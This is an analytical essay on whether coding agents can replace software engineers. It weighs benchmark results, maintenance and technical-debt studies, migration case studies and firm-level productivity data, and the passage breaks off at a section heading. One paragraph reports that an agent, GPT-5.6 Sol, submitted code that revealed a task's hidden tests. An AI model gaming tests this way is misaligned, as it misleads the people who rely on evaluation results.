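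The gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers seems to have narrowed since METR's experiment, but it hasn't closed. When FrontierCode launched in June 2026, the best model scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. By September, OpenAI listed three models at about 53% on a set of the same size in version 1.1. That version also gives zero to agents that look up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that on version 2.0, Fable 5.1 scored 32.4% and Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 49.1%. Scores are comparable only within a version. An acceptable change can lose points for style, so the share of acceptable changes is probably somewhat higher than the score.

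The Decoder reported a larger gap in June, with Fable 5 scoring 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode. The second score covers only FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks, so much of the gap may come from their difficulty rather than the stricter standard. FrontierCode also draws on well-known projects with demanding maintainers. A restaurant's booking page has no such maintainer, and plenty of corporate code written by people would presumably fail the same review.

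### What one request leaves open

Most of these benchmarks ask for a change to an existing program. One-shot generation of a whole program is harder to judge, because the request settles so little. OpenAI advertises that GPT-6 Astra can create and host a web app directly from a prompt. Suppose the council types "turn our parking permit form into an online service" and attaches the PDF. The agent can read the questions off the form, but not the answers to these:

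- Two people at one address apply on the same day. Is the second application a duplicate, or does it come from a flatmate?
- A resident's connection drops while the proof of residence is uploading. Does the site keep the rest of the application?
- May every caseworker open every applicant's scanned documents, or only those for their own cases?
- A household holds two permits and one expires tomorrow. Can it apply for the replacement today?

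A better model would not necessarily get these right, because the council has not decided them yet. Two councils could decide them differently, and both resulting programs would satisfy the request.

An agent can guess at details the request leaves out. For example, it might treat a second application from the same address as a correction and replace the first one. That works when a resident has mistyped a number plate, but in a shared house it could delete a flatmate's application. For many other details a guess is fine, since nobody at the council minds whether the button is labelled "Submit" or "Send".

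The agent can also ask questions. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it can carry on with other parts of the work while it waits. If nobody replies, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but holds off on consequential decisions. The question about scanned documents ought to count as consequential, but the agent has to recognise that, and somebody at the council has to know the answer.

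The third possibility, that the agent leaves the matter out, is the hardest to notice. Connections rarely drop on the computer where the agent runs its tests, so a program that does nothing about lost connections passes every test and works in the demonstration. Then a resident on a train presses "Submit", sees an error and presses it again, and the council receives two applications. Whether that causes trouble depends on what the agent guessed the program should do with duplicates.

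Even professional writers of benchmark tasks omit requirements. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro and found prompts that left out details the hidden tests enforced and an agent could not reasonably have inferred. OpenAI attributes such problems to the tasks' origin in issue reports, which were part of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. The people who first did the work therefore had more than a single request to work from.

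A request to change an existing program leaves fewer details undecided than a request for a new one, because a new program has no code for the agent to consult. An agent that adds a question to the permit form can look up how the form already treats duplicates. FrontierCode relies on agents doing this. Its task descriptions are a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, and Lu and colleagues expect the agent to work out what the maintainer wants from the same material a human contributor would have.

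### How small error rates add up

Even an agent that rarely makes a mistake will often get something wrong in a large program. Suppose the permit service has 100 requirements, and the agent meets each one 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so only about 37% of programs are entirely right. If checks then catch and correct nine errors in ten, the error rate for each requirement falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the share rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Size matters as much as checking, as other numbers of requirements show:

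| Requirements | All met, no further checks | All met, checks catch nine errors in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

With 100 requirements and no checks, 37% of programs meet every requirement, and most of the rest come close. Another 37% miss exactly one requirement, 18% miss two, and only about 8% miss three or more. Someone who tried out the service might find one missing requirement in an afternoon, and the agent might fix it in minutes.

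The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but errors with a common cause tend to occur together. If the agent misunderstands who counts as a resident, it may get the address check, the two-permit limit and the renewal letters wrong. At the same average error rate, this clustering leaves more programs entirely right but makes the faulty ones worse. In the extreme case, where each program gets all 100 requirements right or all of them wrong, 99% of programs meet every requirement and 1% meet none.

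Uneven difficulty, by contrast, lowers the share of programs that are entirely right. If the agent always meets 98 of the requirements but meets each of the other two only half the time, the average is still 99%, but only 25% of programs are entirely right. The Rails results suggest that real failures are uneven. Fable 5.1 attempted each of 21 tasks three times and failed five runs in all. It solved 20 of the tasks at least once, so three of the five failures were on the one remaining task. If failures fell at random, that would happen about once in 190 times. Running the agent again is a good way to fix chance failures but doesn't help much with a task it cannot do.

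Checks can share the errors they are supposed to catch. An agent that misunderstands "resident" will probably write tests with the same misunderstanding, and those tests will pass. It is too optimistic to assume that checks catch nine in ten errors of that kind. The calculation also leaves out any requirement that nobody thought of, such as handling a lost connection.

### Specifications, tests, other agents and people

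One way to improve on a single short request is to write a specification, which settles decisions before the agent starts. The council's specification could state that applications from one address count as separate unless the names match. The agent would then not have to guess, but someone at the council would have to think of the case first.

Feldt, Lenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Semi-Executable Stack*, call such documents "semi-executable", because they shape what software does but a person or a model still has to interpret them. They expect engineers to spend more of their effort on specifications, prompts and checks. They also expect organisations to need more engineering to validate software as more people create it. Their paper is a conceptual argument and does not test either prediction.

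Standing instructions are a kind of specification that takes less work per task, since one set applies to many tasks. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode with instructions to follow each project's conventions and avoid unrelated changes. It did not publish a score for the model without these instructions, so their effect is unknown.

Tests leave less to interpretation. A test for the council's rule about flatmates is a small program that submits two applications with different names and checks that both reach the queue. The agent can run it after every edit. But tests can easily check too little and let incomplete work pass. They can also reject correct work because it doesn't use a particular wording or function name. OpenAI found both faults in SWE-Bench Pro.

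An agent whose goal is to pass the tests may also do so in unintended ways. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had submitted work containing code to reveal a task's hidden tests. When agents write their own tests, FrontierCode also runs those tests on the old code as a safeguard. They should fail there, because a test that passes both before and after the change doesn't detect the change.

A second agent can review the first agent's work. This should catch slips, but if both run on the same model and read the same request, they may well misunderstand it in the same way. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro allows a rough comparison of agents and people as reviewers. Agents found 27.4% of the tasks broken, with a researcher making the final judgement, while experienced engineers, working five to a task, found 34.1% broken. They disagreed most about tests that checked too little, which engineers marked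 as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks and agents in 4.1%. If the engineers were right, the agents were weakest at noticing what was missing, and a missing rule about lost connections is the same kind of fault.

A person can also try the software at intervals and correct it, as Alberta's infrastructure staff did every two weeks. A caseworker who sees two flatmates' applications merged into one will notice at once, even if nobody wrote a rule about flatmates. This is the only one of these methods that reliably brings in knowledge the council never wrote down, but it takes up people's time.

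### Fermat's Last Theorem and software that a machine can check

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This proof shows how far agents can get when a computer can check every step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and written for mathematicians, so the agents had to rewrite a simplified version of it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

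Dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems for the final version. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them which part to tackle next but gave no other mathematical help. The agents produced about six billion tokens, or short pieces of text. That output alone would cost around $300,000 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic calls roughly comparable to the model used.

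The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and colleagues at Columbia University had built. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind it, describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could see which statements still needed a proof and work on one while other agents worked on others. Lean checked each proof, so no agent had to rely on another's unchecked work.

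People needed to be sure of only two things at the end: that Lean accepted the proof, and that the final statement really was Fermat's Last Theorem. An automatic comparison with the statement in Lean's main library confirmed the second. The complete specification fits on one line. The code didn't need to be short, and at 13 million lines it is more than five times the size of that library. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to produce such a proof, considers the result robust enough to build on. But the agents were translating an existing argument, and Buzzard thinks the result tells us nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

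The nearest equivalent in corporate software is also translation. When a company moves a program to a newer language or database, the old program serves as the specification, and engineers can run both versions on the same data and compare the results. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 completed a migration across 50 million lines of code in a day. Stripe estimated that a whole team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand. Several of the government rebuilds also had an old system to copy. Agents are still not reliable on every migration task. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9% on OpenAI's migration tests.

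Other routine work has answers that a machine can check, such as a fee calculation with published examples, or a link to a payment service that documents its messages. On the permit form, a program can check that postcodes are valid and that no household gets a third permit, but a person has to judge whether residents understand the error messages and whether a bank statement is good enough proof of address. None of these experiments measures how much corporate software a machine can check and how much needs human judgment, and without that figure, success in Lean can't be used to work out a success rate for business software.

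### Agents in a loop

Defenders of premise 1 can reply that almost nobody needs a perfect program from one request. Similarly, METR does not treat the rejection of first attempts in its own experiment as a limit on what agents can do, because human developers usually revise their work after a review. It also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with code quality.

This is a good reply. If most faulty programs miss only one or two requirements, a few rounds of correction should get most of them to an acceptable standard. A run on a small web task costs about $1.20 in computing, so an extra round adds little expense. Premise 1 doesn't mention one-shot generation, so it holds if agents can build conventional software with people answering questions and trying out the results. The evidence from late 2026 mostly supports that for ordinary web applications.

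But a loop fixes only the errors that a person or a test detects. The crash on last year's applications produced an error message, so the agent could fix it without help. Deleting the flatmate's application produces no message, and the council may first hear of it when the flatmate gets a parking fine. Somebody has to test the awkward cases before then and decide what should happen in each. That person may be the council's permit manager rather than an engineer, in which case the reply gives some support to the claim that agents can replace engineers.

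## Maintenance and architecture after the first version

Premise 2 is that organisations can keep their software running, and change it, with little engineering labour. For a system that lasts many years, this matters more than the speed of the first build, because most of the work comes after launch.

### What maintenance consists of

Researchers usually sort maintenance into four kinds. E. Burton Swanson proposed the first three in 1976, and others later added the fourth. Corrective maintenance fixes faults, such as the permit form's crash on last year's applications. Adaptive maintenance responds to changes outside the program, as when the login provider retires the version the form relies on. Perfective maintenance gives users something new or better, such as another question or a faster page. Preventive maintenance adds tests or tidies the code so that later work is easier. Xia and Miller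 (2026) still classify changes this way in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, with a fifth category for releases and build settings. By this definition, much of maintenance is the same kind of work as building the program, and an agent that can add a question to the form can already do some of it.

Maintenance takes around 70% of software's total cost, according to an analysis by Barry Boehm cited in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). The figure is a rough guide at best, because Boehm did his best-known work on software costs in the 1970s and early 1980s, when companies ran programs on their own mainframes and could buy few ready-made components.

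Any such share also depends on how long the system lasts. Suppose the permit form takes 60 hours to build and 20 hours a year to maintain. Maintenance makes up 25% of the total after one year and 70% after seven. If an agent cuts the building to six hours and does none of the maintenance, the seven-year total falls from 200 hours to 146, a saving of just 27%. Maintenance now makes up 96% of the total, even though it takes no longer than before. (A rising maintenance share is therefore poor evidence that agents write bad code.)

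### One rule in 25 places

Architecture means the decisions about how to divide a system into parts and connect them, which are hard to change later. Suppose the council has put 40 forms online, and 25 of them check whether the applicant is a resident. The developers can write that check into each form, or write it once and have all 25 forms call it. Separate copies are quicker at first, because teams don't have to agree on one definition of a resident or worry about each other's forms.

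Then a new law makes students resident only at their term-time address. With separate copies, an engineer has to find all 25, which won't look alike. One form compares postcodes, another looks up the council tax record, and a third checks residency in the code that calculates the fee. At two hours per form, the change takes 50 hours. With a 99% chance of getting each copy right, the engineer has a 0.99²⁵, or about 78%, chance of getting all 25 right. If the engineer misses one, the council may give a student a parking permit but refuse the same student an allotment.

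With a shared check, the engineer changes one piece of code and reruns the tests for all 25 forms, which might take four hours. A mistake affects every form, which also makes it easier to notice. Sharing becomes awkward when the same rule no longer applies everywhere. If people already on the allotment waiting list keep the old definition, the shared code needs an exception, and after a dozen exceptions it may be harder to follow than the separate copies were.

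The 46-hour difference is an example of technical debt. The developers took a shortcut that saved time when they built the forms but makes later changes take longer. An agent might edit the 25 copies in minutes, which would reduce the debt, provided it finds them all.

### Why agents might make later changes harder

Sceptics expect agents to produce the version with 25 copies. In Bhati's version of the argument, agents are biased towards writing more code, because producing it takes little effort, and towards local fixes, because redesigning a whole program uses many tokens. An agent adding one form has little reason to reorganise the other 24, and nobody will notice that it copied the residence check, because the form works.

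*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 built a command-line program in eight steps. The main function grew from 38 lines to 240. Seven options each had their own pair of matching branches, where a developer would probably have written one helper function and used it for all seven.

Like FrontierCode, Senior SWE-Bench measures more than test results. It scores agents on whether their code works, then again with design preferences included. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 56.8% on the first measure and 15.9% on the second, while Claude Fable 5 scored 46.5% and 29.1%.

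Sceptics also worry that nobody will understand the code well enough to change it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The agent users scored substantially lower on questions about what their code contained and what it was for. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, found no stark difference on questions about how a change in the code would affect the website. An engineer looking for copies of the residence check would need to know what the code contains, which is where the agent users did worse. Still, these were students on one small project, and anyone who has forgotten what a function does can ask an agent to explain it.

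### Agents that extend their own code

The most direct test is to make an agent build on its own earlier code. SlopCodeBench does this with 36 problems split into 196 steps. The agent starts from scratch, and at each later step it receives a new requirement and its earlier code, but not the previous conversation. It never sees the tests. Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models on the benchmark, most of them from the first half of 2026.

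No agent completed every step of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all old and new tests at 14.8% of the steps. Progress since then has been slow. In a November 2026 copy of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra had the top score of 16.33%, passing 32 steps compared with GPT-5.5's 29.

The standard is strict, however. The hidden tests cover cases that the instructions only imply, nobody corrects the agent, and an error at the second step counts against every later step. GPT-5.5 passed 66.8% of the steps when judged only on behaviour that the instructions state or show.

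Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code's structure. They gave each function a weight:

weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

They defined erosion as the share of total weight in functions with more than ten paths. For example, suppose a program has one 100-line function with 12 paths, which weighs 120, and ten 16-line functions with three paths each, which weigh 12 apiece. Its erosion is 120/240, or 0.5.

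Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded, rose in 75.5%. Agents' code averaged 0.68 on erosion, twice the 0.34 that Orlanski and colleagues found in 473 open-source Python projects maintained by people. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of those projects.

It is less clear that the erosion did harm. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid wordy and over-engineered code, its erosion score fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Code that scored better on erosion was no easier for the agent to extend, at least over the three to eight steps of a problem. Results for the newest models are also mixed. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.158 on verbosity, below the open-source projects' average of 0.19, but 0.559 on erosion, well above theirs.

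People can influence the structure of the code that agents write. In *Skeleton Coding* (2026), setting out a program's functions in advance cut erosion from 0.66 to 0.56 on SlopCodeBench. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) gave agents feedback on how complex their code was. A manual review found that in 17 of the 20 largest reductions in complexity, the agent had split the code into named parts that a developer could test separately. But the effect of such instructions also depends on the architecture the agent starts from, according to *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026). A council that already has a shared residence check may therefore get different results from the same instructions than one with 25 copies of the check.

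### Bad structure or old mistakes?

If later changes go wrong, the cause may be poor structure or earlier mistakes that the agent never fixed. Newer benchmarks are designed to separate the two.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including ones running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 73 features from the histories of real projects. The agents built each feature in stages. They passed 62.7% of the first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked. For Opus 5.5, which did best, the figures were 83.6% and 49.3%.

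Compounding errors can explain much of that fall, even if agents get no worse at later stages. The features had 3.6 stages on average, and an agent with an independent 83.6% chance of passing each stage would complete them all about 52% of the time (0.836³·⁶ ≈ 0.52), close to Opus 5.5's result. Mistakes did tend to cluster, though. Agents got the next stage's new behaviour right 70.2% of the time after passing a stage, but only 22.6% of the time after failing one. In about 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never detected the earlier error. Agents rarely broke what already worked, doing so in only 3.3% of the features whose new behaviour was right.

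In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a paired design to test the cause more directly. They assembled 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects and had an agent do each later task twice, once on top of the human developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. Across 1,996 such pairs, with five coding systems and two models, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work.

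Almost all of this came from earlier mistakes. In two-thirds of the cases where agents started from their own code, that code already failed tests from earlier tasks. Where the inherited code passed all those tests, and the agent had not already solved the next task by accident, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' (margin of error from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 better). Pan and colleagues conclude that agents should make sure every earlier test still passes before finishing a change. But the median change was only 17 lines long, and three changes may be too few for the effects of bad structure to appear.

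An earlier experiment did find that agent-written code was harder for an agent to work on than human code that passed the same tests. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), Patel, Hou and colleagues removed functions from real projects and had an agent rewrite them. They then gave the agent a further task on either its own version or the human original. They used 1,377 tasks and tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and two open-weight models. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent did worse on its own version, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The average drop was smallest for bug fixes, at about four points, and largest for restructuring, at about eight.

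The usual measures of complexity did not explain the gap. One of the clearer warning signs was that the rewritten code handled bad input or errors differently from the original, such as by substituting a default value where the human version raised an error. In the permit form, this might mean treating a missing address as an empty one, which causes no trouble until somebody adds a letter that uses the address. The human version also had an advantage, because developers had written the follow-on task and its tests while working from that version. In the 454 cases where only one version led to success, it was the agent's version 35.7% of the time.

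These experiments suggest that agents leave mistakes in their code, sometimes in behaviour that no test covers, and later build on them. This is a narrower objection than the usual one. Nobody has shown that the code's untidy structure does comparable damage, although no benchmark here runs beyond ten stages, and the council's residence check might not cause trouble for years.

### What happened to agents' code in real projects

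Xia and Miller used the public change histories of 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026 to track whether lines written by agents such as Claude Code and Codex were later changed or deleted. At any given time, agent-written lines were 11% more likely than human-written ones to be changed or deleted, but the margin of error ranged from 15% less likely to 45% more likely, so this does not show a clear difference.

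Bug fixes and other corrections changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate than people's. The absolute gap was small. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. There was no clear difference in how often projects reverted the two kinds of code. A tool that scans for security weaknesses flagged agents' code 1.14 times as often per line as people's, and 1.51 times as often for severe weaknesses. Agents' code also fared worse in projects that merged more changes without review.

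*Will It Survive?* (2026) found a more favourable result for agents in 648,959 lines from 215 projects. With each set of changes weighted equally, agents' lines were 17% less likely than human lines to be modified at any given time. However, Rahman and colleagues summarise a study by Popescu and colleagues in which human lines lasted longer over the first three weeks than those of all five agents studied.

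The disagreement led Rahman and colleagues to analyse the data behind *Will It Survive?* in 88 ways. For agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, almost every method suggested that the code lasted longer than code written by people. For Devin, which works with less supervision, treating every line as independent evidence led 15 of 22 methods to suggest that its code was changed sooner than people's. That number fell to three once the analysis accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together.

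Rahman and colleagues also cast doubt on the higher rate of bug fixes. When they applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result depended on how they sorted changes into bug fixes and other work. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgement, and language models agreed much better. Xia and Miller had combined rules with a language model, and their classifications closely matched the labels one of them gave 100 changes by hand, so the question is open.

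Survival is an ambiguous measure because a line of code may last either because it is correct or because developers are afraid to change it. If an agent had copied the residence check into 25 forms, all 25 copies would count as surviving until the law changed.

Duplication and complexity may therefore be better warning signs. Patel and colleagues cite several analyses of GitHub in which copied code became more common as AI assistants spread, though other things also changed in those years. In about 800 projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, He and colleagues found that output rose temporarily, while complexity and automated warnings rose and stayed high. Xia and Miller, who describe this study, add that the extra complexity eventually slowed the projects.

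### People taking over code written with AI

Only one of these studies, *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), had new developers take over the code and timed them. It recruited 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 participants added a feature to a small Java web application, with or without AI. In the second, the other 75 each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI.

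The new developers took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the program they inherited had been written with AI. AI had clearly helped in the first phase, where the developers who used it finished in 30.7% less time at the median. If working faster made their code worse, the difference did not show up when someone else took over.

But with only 75 participants, the study could reliably detect only large differences. It would have missed a medium-sized one more than 40% of the time, so it can't rule out moderate harm to maintainability. Borg and colleagues ran it in late 2024, when participants mostly used Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and saw nobody hand the whole task to an agent. Someone who accepts suggestions one at a time probably reads more of the code than someone who delegates the task. The study is therefore weak evidence about agents, even though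 it is good evidence that AI assistance needn't harm maintainability.

### Agents as maintainers

Defenders of premise 2 reply that agents can do the maintenance too, and agents already do some of it. In the projects Xia and Miller studied, agents made nearly half of the later changes to agent-written lines and nearly half of the bug fixes, and people made the rest. Rahman and colleagues found that people made most of the changes to agents' code by every measure they used.

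Agents can also write the tests and documentation that old systems lack. If the main danger shown by the experiments above is that earlier mistakes go unnoticed, a full set of tests removes much of it. But an agent can only write tests for what the program does now. If the permit form wrongly rejects students, a test based on its present behaviour will pass while the fault remains and fail when someone fixes it.

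A framework upgrade at PagerDuty, which sells software for handling technical incidents, shows how useful existing tests can be. Forrest Evans, a product manager who is not a software engineer, describes the upgrade in *How AI Tools Accelerated a PM’s 6-Month Framework Migration to 9 days* (Evans, 2026). Rundeck, one of the company's products, depended on an outdated version of Grails, a toolkit for web applications. Moving to the new version meant upgrading six other components and changing more than 400 files. Consultants had quoted six months and $200,000 to $300,000.

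Evans used Cursor with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the code compiled by the end of the first day. At the start of the second day, 221 of Rundeck's 5,100 automated tests failed. The failures fell into patterns, so one explanation often fixed many of them, and Evans had the AI record each pattern for reuse. By day five, 17 tests were failing.

Evans then installed the program in a test environment, and the administrator could not log in. The new version of the programming language compared objects differently, so the program treated the administrator's user name and role, both called "admin", as duplicates and discarded one, which removed the administrator's rights. Finding the cause took six hours. The AI helped, but according to Evans the repair required understanding how Rundeck grants permissions.

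After nine days, 5,083 tests passed and 17 still failed, the same number as on day five. Engineers had yet to review and finish the work. Evans puts the speed-up at 40 to 60 times, but six months is only about 20 times as long as nine days. The quoted $200 covers the AI tools but not Evans's time. Evans recommends two to three hours of engineer review a day alongside such work, which would add 18 to 27 hours over nine days.

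Even at half the claimed speed, this would save a lot of time on work that companies tend to postpone for years. The task was also close to ideal for an agent, because the program had to do what it did before, thousands of tests could check that, and the component makers had published guides to the changes. If the council's form had no tests, the same upgrade would compile just as quickly, but nobody would know which 4% was broken.

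### Rewriting instead of repairing

A bolder reply is that technical debt no longer matters much, because an agent can write the program again. Suppose bad structure adds ten hours to every change to the council's forms, and the council expects 12 more changes. A rewrite saves time if it takes less than 120 hours. Rewriting by hand might take 200 hours, so the council would keep the old code. With an agent, the writing may take a day or two, and nearly all the remaining time goes into checking that the new program does what the old one did.

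*Artificial Intelligence can Erase Technical Debt* describes how Sean Goggins, a computer science professor, rewrote Augur in April 2026. Augur was a nine-year-old Python program that collects data on the health of open-source projects. About 155 people had contributed code to it, and it had 259 open issues. Working with Claude Code, Goggins produced a replacement in Go, called Aveloxis, in five days and submitted a grant proposal in the same week. Goggins estimates that Aveloxis resolves more than 80% of Augur's issues.

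The agent had a lot of guidance. Goggins had helped to create Augur, had maintained it for nine years and knew the complaints against it. The replacement had to store everything Augur stored, and the database of more than 108 tables served as a detailed specification. Goggins told the agent to write tests for each feature and confirm that they failed before writing the code.

The most important architectural decision also came from Goggins. Augur had collected different types of data in parallel, each at its own pace, so a project's messages could be a month or more out of date while its other data was current. Aveloxis collects everything for one project before starting the next. An agent asked only to translate Augur might well have kept the parallel collection and the worst problem it caused.

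Goggins had run the rewrite on up to 1,000 projects without trouble and was testing it on 10,000, but large Augur installations handle over 100,000. Goggins acknowledges that the new program may have bugs that nobody has found yet. According to the same article, AI can also create technical debt faster than people can if its users cannot say very explicitly how the software should work.

Few old systems have an owner like that. Many contain rules that nobody remembers adding, such as an exception for a street whose even-numbered houses lie in the next parking zone. If the system were rewritten from the council's written policy, the exception would be lost, and the council would find out when residents complained. Copying the old program would keep the exception, along with any mistakes. Alberta's staff captured some of this knowledge by filming themselves using the old systems before the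 rebuild, but the recordings can show only the cases that came up during filming.

Rewriting also doesn't remove the need for architecture. If the agent rebuilds one form at a time, the council may end up with 25 new copies of the residence check in place of the old ones.

### Which systems the objection applies to

The objection is weak for small, standalone programs. If a restaurant's booking page becomes a mess after two years, the owner can have an agent build another and needs to carry over only the list of bookings. The objection is also weak for upgrades and translations of well-tested software, where the new version can be checked against the old one, and for systems whose owner knows them as well as Goggins knew Augur. Premise 2 is already plausible in these cases.

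Organisations still need some engineering labour for software in which many parts share rules, faults can go unnoticed and few tests exist, even though agents can do most of the editing. An insurer's claims system fits that description, and so do the council's 25 forms, where a wrong definition of "resident" produces no error message. Somebody has to know which rules belong together, decide whether odd behaviour is a mistake, and keep earlier mistakes from accumulating. An organisation may need more engineering labour if it uses the time agents save to build more forms.

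It is hard to say how much labour maintenance will require. These studies measure tests passed, lines changed and hours spent on single tasks, and none records what an organisation spends on maintaining an agent-built system over several years. Agents that build whole programs have been on general sale only since 2025, so hardly any such system is old enough to provide that data.

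## The parts of the job that are not writing code

Premise 3, that employers pay engineers mainly for building, determines how much of the payroll a coding agent can affect. A fast agent frees most of an engineer's week if writing code takes up most of it, but even an instant and perfect agent frees only a quarter of the week if writing code takes up a quarter.

### How engineers divide their time

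Estimates of the share of software work spent on coding vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor quote a 2019 paper that summarised earlier studies and put coding at 9% to 61% of developers' time. The paper's own data on 6,000 developers at Microsoft were consistent with this. More recently, Dubach put writing code at 25–35% of the software development cycle.

These figures don't measure quite the same thing. The development cycle includes the hours of designers, testers and managers, who write little code, so coding probably takes a larger share of engineers' own time than of the cycle. Studies may also define coding differently. An engineer who spends an afternoon working out why last year's permit applications crash the caseworker's screen, then changes three lines, could log the afternoon as coding or as debugging. Engineers also write code during maintenance, so the coding share isn't the same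 as the building share in premise 3.

Agents also help with work other than writing code. Narayanan and Kapoor cite SWE-chat, a collection of open-source developers' exchanges with coding agents. The most common aim in these exchanges was to understand existing code (19%), ahead of generating new code (13%). The developers volunteered their logs, so they may not be typical.

### The limit on speeding up one part of a job

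Suppose a change to the permit form takes an engineer ten hours, three of them writing code. An agent writes the code five times as fast, which cuts the three hours to 36 minutes. The other seven hours stay as they were, so the change now takes 7.6 hours and the whole job is 10/7.6, or 1.32, times faster. In general, if a share f of the work becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

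Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. As s grows, f/s approaches zero, so the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f), a limit that no improvement in the agent can raise.

| Share of time spent writing code (f) | Code written twice as fast | Five times as fast | Instantly (the ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| 61% | 1.44 | 1.95 | 2.56 |
| 70% | 1.54 | 2.27 | 3.33 |

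The effect on jobs depends more on the total engineering hours saved than on how much faster coding gets. With an agent that writes code five times as fast, a firm that wants the same output needs 24% fewer engineering hours if coding was 30% of the work, and 56% fewer if it was 70%. The range in the 2019 paper therefore includes both a minor saving in hours and a very large one.

The formula assumes that the rest of the work takes as long as it did before, but agents could make it longer or shorter. If one of the seven other hours was code review, and reviewing the agent's code takes two hours instead of one, the change takes 8.6 hours and the speed-up falls from 1.32 to 1.16. But agents can also shorten debugging, testing and review, which would make the speed-up higher than the formula predicts. We need data from companies to know which happens in practice.

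### Output at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed software work from the first line of code to the finished feature. They used records from Jellyfish, which sells companies software for tracking their engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms and about 300 million work events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes on GitHub, tasks in the tracking system Jira and meetings in Google Calendar. The data also show when each firm adopted Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code.

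The firms adopted these tools at different times, so early adopters can be compared with later ones. Suppose one firm adopts agents in June and another the following January. If pull requests rise by 30% at the first firm between June and December, and by 7% at the second, the difference of 23 percentage points is an estimate of the agents' effect on pull requests. A slow summer or a hiring boom would affect both firms and cancel out. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design.

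The method works only if early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths. It would mislead if firms tended to buy agents just as they were about to speed up anyway. Chen and Stratton argue that when a firm adopts depends heavily on how long it spends on security checks, legal approval and pilot projects, which plausibly has little to do with its growth.

They estimated the effects of assistants and agents separately. A commit is a saved change to the code, and an epic is a whole project or feature in Jira.

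| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Finished Jira issues and epics | No significant rise | No significant rise |

The estimates for finished work were positive but small. Firms might have been finishing about as many issues as before, but larger ones, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. They found no sign that the average issue had grown.

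A finding of no significant rise in finished work doesn't rule out a rise. For agents, the data exclude only gains above 12%, so up to about half of the extra pull requests could have become finished work. Chen and Stratton describe this as incomplete pass-through, where pass-through is the share of a gain at one step, such as writing code, that reaches a firm's final output or employment.

Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November with data from 655 firms up to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that in the new version, agents raised lines of code by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and finished issues by 13.7%. Chen and Stratton consider the estimate for finished issues borderline, and it is above the ceiling in the August version. The two versions aren't strictly comparable because their samples differ, but the newer one suggests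 that a bit over a third of the gain in pull requests reached finished work. Agents also improved during the extra months.

### The queue for code review

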